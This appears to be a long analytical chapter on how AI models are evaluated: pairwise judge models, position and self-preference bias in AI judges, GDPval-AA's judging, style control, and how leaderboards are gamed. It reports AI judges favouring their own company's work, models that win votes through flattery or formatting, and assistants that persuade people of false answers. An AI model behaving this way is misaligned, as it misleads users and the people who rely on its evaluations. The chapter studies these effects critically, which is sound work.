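A judge who picks the better work with probability 0.5 contributes no information. If the probability is 0.1, the judge has probably misread the instructions, and the verdicts are still useful because the fitted model can reverse them.

The evaluator estimates the works' strengths and the judges' qualities together, by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most likely. Judges who often agree with the estimated ranking get a high quality score η, and their verdicts count for more. If one work is far better than another, a judge with an η of 0.95 picks it with odds of 19 to 1 and a judge with an η of 0.6 with odds of only 1.5 to 1, so one verdict from the first judge outweighs seven opposing verdicts from judges like the second.

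Crowd-BT also widens the gaps between ratings. Suppose all judges have a quality of 0.9 and one model wins 74% of its comparisons with another. Plain Bradley–Terry puts the models 182 Elo points apart. Crowd-BT treats some of the losses as judges' errors, estimates the underlying win probability at 80%, and puts the models 241 points apart in the same order.

The method has no outside standard of quality, so it rewards judges for agreeing with each other. If two judges always pick the prettier sales forecast and a third checks the arithmetic, the third gets the low η. A few comparisons with a known answer, such as a good forecast against the same forecast with a wrong total, would expose this mistake.

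Crowd-BT also assumes that a poor judge errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. Qian and colleagues propose an alternative, BT-σ, that divides the gap between two works' strengths by a number σₖ for each judge:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ))

A judge with a large σ is close to guessing when two works are similar but still gets the obvious pairs right, which seems a better description of a tired or inexperienced expert. BT-σ also uses the probabilities that AI judges attach to their verdicts, whereas Crowd-BT needs plain choices. In tests on AI-written text, BT-σ ranked the texts better than simply averaging the judges. Judges with a smaller σ also tended to have fewer cycles in their verdicts.

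### Position bias

The order in which an AI judge reads two deliverables can change its verdict. In April 2026, Doroshenko, who tracks AI benchmarks in a newsletter, listed the results of a position-bias test of 27 models. Even the best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, reversed 19.8% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

Randomising the order of the two answers prevents either side from gaining an advantage overall, but position still causes random errors in individual verdicts. If position decides 20% of the verdicts, about half of those will be wrong where one answer is better, so position alone would cause errors in about 10% of comparisons.

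A better remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Qian and colleagues average the two results:

p′ = ½ (p₁ + p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives deliverable A when A comes first, and p₂ is the probability when A comes second. If the judge gives A 70% in the first reading and 45% in the second, the average is 57.5%, a slight preference for A. Judging each pair twice doubles the cost, which matters much less with an AI judge than with an expert at $86 a comparison.

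### Self-preference

A model judge may also favour its own work, or the work of models from the same company. This is harder to measure than position bias because the work might actually be better. If a judge from OpenAI picks OpenAI's deliverables 60% of the time, that alone doesn't show bias. But if experts pick them 52% of the time in the same comparisons, self-preference is an obvious possible explanation for the eight-point difference.

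GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Some decline was to be expected, because experts also agree less with each other when a strong model's work is close in quality to the professional's. But that doesn't explain why the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies. Agreement scores don't show whether the grader's errors favour OpenAI's models, so to establish self-preference, OpenAI would have to publish the grader's win rate for each model next to the experts'.

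Artificial Analysis looked for the same bias in Gemini 3 Pro, GDPval-AA's first judge. The notes to *Artificial Analysis*, an interview with the company's George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, report that extensive testing found no self-preference. This is consistent with a July 2026 snapshot of the original scale by systems-analysis.ru, in which the best Google model ranked ninth. A small bias could still have gone unnoticed, because the models in seventh to eleventh place were within 25 points of each other.

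Using judges from several companies reduces the effect of self-preference. Qian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large judge and was less biased towards related models. But a panel works only if its members make different mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to judge AI work on GDPval tasks against professionals' deliverables. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, so the models were far from interchangeable.

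Zeinali and colleagues also compared the Google judge with human experts. It agreed with them on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, when ties counted as wins. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be from about 55% to 84%. The judge was also given the task's rubric, so the result is little evidence of how well a judge would do if it had to decide for itself what matters.

### How GDPval-AA uses model judges

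In GDPval-AA, each AI system attempts the 220 open tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computer that holds the task's reference files. The system can run code, search the web, open pages and look at images. It then submits its files or abandons the task. A judge ranks two systems' deliverables for the same task without seeing the systems' names.

The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge and allowed 100 turns per task. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 2, which raised the limit to 250 turns, introduced a rotating panel of judges and set human performance at 1000 points.

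systems-analysis.ru describes the panel as choosing each winner together. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, however, one judge sampled from a panel of three decides each comparison. The difference matters. A majority vote would correct many individual errors, while sampling leaves each verdict as noisy as before and only spreads any bias around.

If each judge favours its own company's work by nine percentage points and decides a third of the comparisons, that company's models gain three percentage points overall, or about 21 Elo points between equal models. These advantages cancel out when two models from companies on the panel are compared, but not when one of them is compared with a model from a company without a judge.

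Artificial Analysis does not name the three judges in its methodology entry for GDPval-AA. For pairwise verdicts in AA-Briefcase, its newer test of office work, it uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If GDPval-AA uses judges from the same companies, Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first in November, had a judge from its own company, while Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in second and third place, did not. They were nine and ten points behind, so a modest self-preference could have decided first place. Artificial Analysis could remove the problem by excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own company's model.

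The change of judges seems to have had little effect on Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, which was 121 points on the original scale and 107 on the version 2 scale. Those leads correspond to expected win rates of 67% and 65%. The turn limit changed too, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the lead was not just a quirk of the Gemini judge.

The current version, 2.1, keeps the panel and fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, using an estimate of judge quality from past GDPval-AA verdicts. Artificial Analysis reports that the ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same, as expected from a correction that mostly stretches the scale. The 1600-point anchor has to be one exact release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because a later build, labelled 1017, is rated 1746.

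In June, GDPval-AA made up 20% of the Intelligence Index, more than any other test. Artificial Analysis had cut its weight to 10% by version 4.3 of the index and removed it in version 5.0, but GDPval-AA continues as a separate leaderboard. The methodology lists the removal without a reason, but version 4.3 had already shifted weight towards tests with private questions or answers, and GDPval-AA's tasks are public.

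### Ethan Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, has been GDPval-AA's most prominent critic. In April 2026, when a single Gemini model did the judging, he praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency but wrote that using Gemini to judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). He wanted people to stop reporting the results.

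Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick objected in June to version 2's reliance on AI judges and to the unclear origin of the human rating, which he thought limited trust in the Intelligence Index.

A judge that agrees with experts only somewhat more often than chance still provides some information, and pooling hundreds of its verdicts can distinguish models that are far apart in quality. On the original scale, GPT-4o scored 348 points and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1890, a gap too large for any plausible bias to explain.

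Mollick's objection is much stronger for models that are close together, and small rating gaps had a large effect on the index. The index subtracted 500 from a model's GDPval-AA rating, divided by 2,000 and gave the result a weight of 20%, so every 100 Elo points added one point to the model's total. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 107 Elo points, which added 1.07 points to its lead in the index. Their published totals were 56 and 55, so the AI judges' verdicts accounted for roughly the whole difference.

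He was also right to question the human anchor, which implied a much higher score for GPT-5.5 against professionals than OpenAI found in its own test. A human rating is credible only if experts confirm a sample of the verdicts behind it. Version 2.1 avoids the question by dropping the human anchor.

### Checking a model judge against experts

An evaluator who can't afford experts for every comparison might use them to correct an AI judge. Suppose the AI judge favours a model in 80% of 1,980 comparisons. Experts then judge a random 200 of these and favour the model in 70%, while the AI judge favoured it in 78% of the same 200. The AI judge's figure is eight points higher than the experts', so subtracting eight points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

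At today's levels of agreement between experts and AI judges, using expert verdicts to correct an AI judge's win rate gives a less precise estimate than using the expert verdicts alone. If the experts and the AI judge disagree on 30% of the 200 comparisons they both judged, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone give a win rate of 70% with a margin of about 6.4 points.

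At a win rate of around 70%, the simple correction helps only if the judge agrees with experts on more than about 79% of comparisons, and GDPval's experts agree with each other less often than that. A weighted correction can get a little more information from a weaker judge, but most of the information still comes from the experts. A few hundred expert verdicts are therefore more useful for estimating how often a model beats professionals than thousands from a judge like GDPval's automated grader.

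## Separating style from substance

A judge may prefer one version because its analysis is better, or because it is longer, tidier or friendlier, and a win rate doesn't show which. Evaluators try to distinguish these reasons by adjusting ratings statistically or by asking judges separate questions about content and presentation.

### How presentation wins comparisons

Length is the best-documented influence. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had an early version of GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions twice, once as concisely as possible and once in as much detail as possible. An AI judge compared both sets with the model's ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. This 41-point difference came from changing one line of instructions to the same model, though the detailed answers may have given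 the reader more information.

Formatting matters to human voters too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a preference arena run by the French government. When an answer used a feature one standard deviation more than its rival did, its estimated odds of winning rose by 19% for bold text, 9% for headings, 7% for lists and 4% for emoji. A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 54% chance of winning, a small advantage that accumulates over thousands of votes.

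Bold text was linked to 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after longer conversations. Voters may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model's work. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

Tone has a similar effect. In 2025 the public arena used an AI model to label the tone of chatbot answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and slightly dismissive ones 78% of the time. One very positive example opens by calling the user's question "very specific and delightful". Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and vote for it when it does.

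### When presentation is part of the work

Voters may be right to take style into account. A stage plot with every microphone in the right place is still bad if a stagehand can't read it in the dark. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned, and reduced the effort they reported. Those studies tested teaching materials, but a client reading a report should benefit in the same way.

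A useful test is whether a client who later learned every fact about both versions would still prefer the same one. Suppose a sales director chooses a forecast because its main figure is in bold on the first page, while the other forecast puts it on page nine. Learning more about the documents would not change that preference, because the layout saved the director time. Now suppose the director chose a forecast because it ran to 40 pages and called the sales plan impressive. On learning that 30 of the pages repeat the first ten, and that the plan was never going to meet its target, the director would want the other forecast. The same feature can pass the test in one case and fail it in another, since a heading can help one reader find a risk and mislead another into thinking that somebody has analysed it.

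People's trust in an answer can change a lot when they learn whether it is correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. The researchers then told them whether the answer was correct. Among participants who had seen an indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.5 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.4 points if it was not.

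These participants did not compare two answers, but people who can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one would have little except presentation to go on if they did. To apply the test to a sample of verdicts, an evaluator can have a specialist list the errors in both deliverables, then show the list to the judge and ask for a second verdict. The share of changed verdicts estimates how often the original judges missed something that mattered to them.

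### Style control as a regression

Testing every verdict this way would be expensive, so public arenas use a statistical adjustment called style control. It adds a term for style to the difference in strength in the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ(x_A − x_B)

Here θ is a model's strength, x measures a style feature such as length, and γ is the weight that judges appear to give that feature. The fit estimates the strengths and γ together. Setting the style difference to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With several features, each gets its own γ.

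Suppose judges compare legal memos from two models, A and B, 850 times. For simplicity, the style difference is +1 when A's memo is longer and −1 when B's is.

| Longer memo | A wins | B wins | Odds for A | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's (700 comparisons) | 300 | 400 | 0.75 | −0.288 |
| A's (150 comparisons) | 100 | 50 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| All 850 | 400 | 450 | 0.89 | −0.118 |

B wins more often overall, with a lead of about 20 Elo points. But each model does better when its own memo is longer, and B's memo is longer in most comparisons. If d is the difference in strength, the first two rows give

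d − γ = −0.288

d + γ = 0.693

Adding the equations and halving gives d = 0.203, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.490. At equal length, A should therefore win with odds of e^0.203, or 1.22 to 1, a win rate of 55%. Controlling for length puts A about 35 Elo points ahead and reverses the ranking, although the votes are the same.

### From AlpacaEval to the public arenas

Length-controlled AlpacaEval was the forerunner of this method. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with one term each for the models' strengths, the difference in length between their responses, and each instruction's difficulty. They passed the length difference through a curve that flattens out, because the tenth extra page should matter less than the first. To get the corrected win rate, they removed the length term and averaged the predictions from the other two terms over all the instructions.

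The correction greatly reduced the benefit of writing more but did not remove it. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterward, those scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail had raised its score from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above an older GPT-4's 15.8%. After the correction, the same request still raised Claude's score from 25.3% to 30.3%, about level with that GPT-4's 30.2%.

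Dubois and colleagues also found that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from .94 to .98. This is good evidence that the corrected AI judge agreed better with the public, but the public's votes had not yet been adjusted for length. The correction may therefore have brought the AI judge's preference for long answers closer to the public's without removing it.

A simple correction for length can also create a new loophole. If a developer cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 answers that had a raw win rate of 3.7%, and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

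The public arena adopted the idea a few months later. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression on length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their combined total, because 20 extra words is a much larger change to a 20-word answer than to a 500-word one. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at .249, compared with .031 for lists, .024 for headings and .019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had an advantage of about 43 Elo points.

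Some models moved a long way on both the original arena and the French one:

| Arena and date | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
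| Compar:IA, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

When many models have similar ratings, small changes in rating can cause large changes in rank. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed the French votes and found that adjusting for formatting changed which model had the higher rating in only 5.3% of the comparisons.

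In 2025, LMArena added emoji and tone to its style controls, after which Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's arena also uses style control, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). But the adjustment doesn't transfer automatically to new kinds of work. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

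The same regression can correct for things other than style. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted with a comparison. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### When better answers are also longer

Style control assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to its quality once the regression has accounted for which model wrote it. In legal work this is often false. Suppose the judges of the 850 memos ignored length and preferred whichever memo covered more of the relevant issues. B's memos usually covered more issues, which takes more space, so they were usually longer. If the votes were the same as in the table, B deserved its 450 wins, and the adjustment ranked the weaker model first.

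Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher raw ratings also tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of .60. Voters may have rewarded the formatting, or better models may have organised their answers better, and the votes alone can't show which explanation is right. LMSYS gives the similar example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

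If the adjustment mostly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was .717 for the raw ranking, .703 after adjusting for formatting, and .635 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. Each drop could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. The index's sample did not include GPT-5.3, so it can't confirm that the model's jump from 47th to first was a successful correction, though the jump may look like one to people who already expected the model to be good. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both rankings.

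The adjustment also needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out about AlpacaEval. If B's memo had been longer in all 850 comparisons, the votes could not show whether B's memos were better or the judges preferred longer ones. The regression would still produce a number, but it would depend on an assumption or on other models' results. The paper suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers when the answers they give naturally vary too little in length.

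Even with plenty of variation, a single weight per feature can correct too little in some subjects and too much in others. On Compar:IA, extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 64% on questions about politics and by 15% on questions about education. The regression can also adjust only for features that someone has measured. A count of headings doesn't show whether they describe the text that follows, and a count of bold phrases doesn't show whether a chart covers the text on a slide. The adjustment doesn't check facts either, so it doesn't discount votes for a false answer that is concise and plainly formatted.

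An experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed would give clearer answers. The study in which lawyers compared legal answers with reversed lengths came close to this design. It linked about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance to length.

### Formatting in GDPval

GDPval's deliverables are mostly files, which leave more room for layout than chat answers do. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude had the higher overall score. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude lost most often because it didn't fully follow the instructions.

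Win rates also varied by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting impressed the judges even where the content was no better, and that the models lost this advantage in plain text.

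Patwardhan and colleagues caution that tasks with text deliverables differ from other tasks in occupation and type. A professional's letter may be harder to beat than a professional's spreadsheet. Comparing Claude with GPT-5 avoids this problem, because both attempted the same tasks. Claude was nine points ahead on Excel files and eight points behind on plain text, so its advantage seems to depend on the format. However, PDF, Excel and miscellaneous files made up over 80% of the deliverables, which leaves few text tasks, so the eight-point gap could be chance. The pattern also doesn't show whether judges were rewarding decoration or spreadsheets that were easier to use.

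A separate experiment shows that some formatting problems are real defects. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long set of general instructions for checking its work. It had to convert each visual file into images, look at every page, and fix any text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It also had to avoid padding and a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, and match each part of the request to a part of the deliverable.

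Before the change in instructions, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and afterwards none did. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of runs in which the model looked at its own files rose from 15% to 97%. Its win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. The team also had the system choose the best of four attempts, but attributes the 5-point gain to the instructions.

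Most of that gain would probably pass the client test, because learning more about a slide deck would not lead a client to prefer the version with text running off the edge. Removing all influence of formatting from GDPval would therefore discard some real improvements. The remaining 64% is also striking, because the model had looked at nearly all of its files and still submitted many with serious faults.

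### Grading analysis and presentation separately

An evaluator can ask about presentation directly instead of estimating its effect afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* does this for 91 tasks in four simulated business projects. Each project lasts several weeks, and together they contain thousands of source files. The AI system might have to find a requirement in a chat log, reconcile it with a spreadsheet, and write a memo or build a slide deck.

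AI judges then grade each deliverable in three ways:

| Grade | Method | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Pass or fail on each criterion | Whether the work follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions |
| Analytical quality | Comparison with another model's work | Which deliverable is more thorough, rigorous and well supported |
| Presentation | Comparison with another model's work | Which deliverable looks more professional |

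The rubric catches errors that both deliverables share. If both sales forecasts use last year's prices, the more thorough one wins on analytical quality, but both fail the criterion that requires current prices.

Asking about style and substance separately reduces the mixing of the two but doesn't eliminate it. A judge deciding which analysis is "more thorough" may still choose the longer one, and clear headings can make reasoning look better than it is. The rubric's judge sees the deliverable but not the outside sources it cites, and is instructed in the prompt not to fail a citation just because it can't be checked. An invented figure with a tidy reference can therefore pass unless a criterion specifies the correct figure.

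Artificial Analysis then combines the three grades into one Elo rating. It turns the rubric results into ratings through synthetic matches, in which a fixed rule rather than a judge compares two models' results. The combined rating is convenient, but it can again let better presentation offset weaker substance. If the three grades count equally, a model that is 90 points ahead on presentation and 45 points behind on both other grades ties with the other model, so a firm that wants a reliable analysis needs the separate scores.

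In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1811 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 124 points behind Opus 5.5, although it had been ten points behind on GDPval-AA in November. This shows that a near-tie on one test of office work may not carry over to another. Because the two tests differ in their tasks as well as their grading, the wider gap doesn't show that Kimi's work is mostly polish.

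A stricter design makes substance a condition for any credit. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a deliverable that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication scores zero. This suits legal filings, where one made-up case can ruin the whole document, but it would be too harsh for a brainstorming memo.

### Polished or agreeable, but wrong

Direct studies of errors suggest that judges often fail to penalize them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Most clients would rather correct a grammatical mistake than discover a false claim after acting on it, so this ordering doesn't match what they want.

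AI judges may have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. This is compatible with the 0.98 correlation between length-controlled AlpacaEval and public votes, because an AI judge can predict what people will like without detecting what is true or safe.

Trust also affects how easily people accept an error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for answers that were sometimes false, and they could persuade participants of the false ones. Assistants with a record of being helpful shifted people's confidence about 31 points more than those with an unhelpful record. Blind comparison should prevent a model's reputation from influencing a judge this way, but only if the judge can't recognise the model from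 its writing. GDPval's experts could sometimes have recognised the model.

The evidence on agreeable answers is weaker. LMArena's results show that voters favour a warm tone, but the effect was modest once the regression included length, with a coefficient of .029 for a very positive tone against .238 for length. The AI model that labelled the answers was also told to consider only their tone, so an answer that calmly agrees with a user's false belief would count as neutral, although it may be more harmful than a cheerful answer that corrects the user. To measure the effect of agreement, researchers would have to show people two equally polite answers, one that confirms their mistake and one that corrects it.

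A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests what such an experiment might find. In a sample of 50, it found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of them with at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. Showing that user a list of errors might not change the vote, because the client test works only for people who accept the facts once they see them.

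## Keeping a leaderboard from being gamed

A developer who knows that voters reward bold text and miss factual errors can climb a leaderboard without doing better work. The incentive is strong because customers and investors follow the rankings. Without breaking any rules, a developer on a public arena can test many private variants of a model and publish the best score, tune a model to voters' tastes, or collect more of the site's prompts and votes than rivals do. A developer can also break the rules by casting false votes.

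### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so if a developer enters several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score is probably too high. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each rating has a 95% interval of ±26 points, which implies a standard error of about 13 points (26 divided by 1.96). The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will typically be about 20 points too high.

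| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, standard error 13 | Average excess of the best score, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 20 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 26 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 29 points | 11 points |

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's score had a standard error of about 5 points after 4,273 votes. With that much error, picking the best of ten variants raises the score by eight points. That barely changes a win rate, but it was twice the gap between first and second place at the time.

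If the variants really differ in quality, the best score partly reflects that difference. For example, if true strength and noise each have a standard deviation of 13 points, the best-scoring of ten variants would be about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be luck.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies were testing many variants in this way. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, Meta had 27 private variants on the main arena and another 16 on the image arena. Google had 10. The researchers identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

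They also tested the effect of luck directly by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, since two identical models with those margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from the noise even if the gap is not statistically significant.

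The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers chose the spread of scores behind these numbers instead of taking it from arena data. The objection is sound, because the scores of 10 variants would need a standard deviation of 65 points for the best to gain 100. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figure for a standard error of 5. Once a model has a few thousand votes, luck alone therefore seems to add closer to 10 points than 100.

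Arena added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. It also argued that companies would privately test many versions anyway, and that testing them under codenames lets the public influence which ones go forward. This is reasonable as long as "best" means the model that arena visitors prefer, which may not be best for a law firm.

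Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no academic lab testing private models between January and March 2025, and suspected that only some providers knew they could enter several. Arena's promise to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants partly supports that suspicion.

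Arena had first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that a company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the private scores.

Two signs of this kind of selection are a burst of codenamed entries from one company before a launch and a score that drops as new votes arrive. New votes are also the simplest safeguard, because they were not used to choose the variant. If the chosen variant has 2,000 votes from private testing and collects another 2,000 after release, pooling the two sets halves the excess in its score, and discarding the test votes removes it.

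Disclosing the number of variants would help readers too. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have chosen from before a published lead loses its statistical support. They studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their answers to fixed test questions. By their simplest calculation, the leading model's advantage would still be statistically sound if its developer had picked it from 17 variants with moderately similar scores (a correlation of at least .56), but not from 27. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants.

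Similar variants inflate the best score less on such a test, because they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants inflated the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Similarity reduces the inflation less in an arena, because different visitors test each variant with different requests. Chance therefore affects the scores of even identical copies largely independently, as it did with Cohere's two copies.

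A company can also benefit from luck without private testing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that openly listing near-copies of a model can help a company, because each copy is another chance at a high score. They propose that every company submit a ranking of its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks a model above its copy, but the copy scores 1520 and the original 1500. Both then receive 1500, so the company gains nothing from the copy's luck.

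### Tuning a model to voters' tastes

The best-known case of tuning to voters' tastes involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised an arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That put it in second place, according to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But Meta released a different version for developers to download.

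The arena's operators then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also added the downloadable version to the arena, where it ranked 32nd on 11 April, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

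Picking the luckiest of several private variants is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Even with wide margins of error, the best of 27 equally good variants gains only about 26 points on average. By comparison, Hays and colleagues note that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th-ranked model 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

Whether Meta cheated is less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions, but it did not say that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. A firm that chose Maverick because of its rank would have got a model that voters liked much less.

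The clearest sign that a model was tuned for voters is a difference between the version entered on the leaderboard and the version released. A model that ranks far higher with voters than on other tests also deserves a closer look, although some models really are more pleasant to talk to than their other scores would suggest. Style control can remove part of the advantage from length and emoji, but it can't show whether buyers will get the model that voters ranked.

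Arena now addresses that problem through its entry rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must then release that model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. In April 2026, Arena still let providers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) for public models under test. The newer rules omit that permission.

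These rules ensure that buyers get the model that voters saw. They don't prevent a company from tuning its released model to please voters, and it is hard to see how a rule could, because making a model more pleasant to use is a legitimate goal.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A company that sees more of what visitors ask can prepare its models for similar requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

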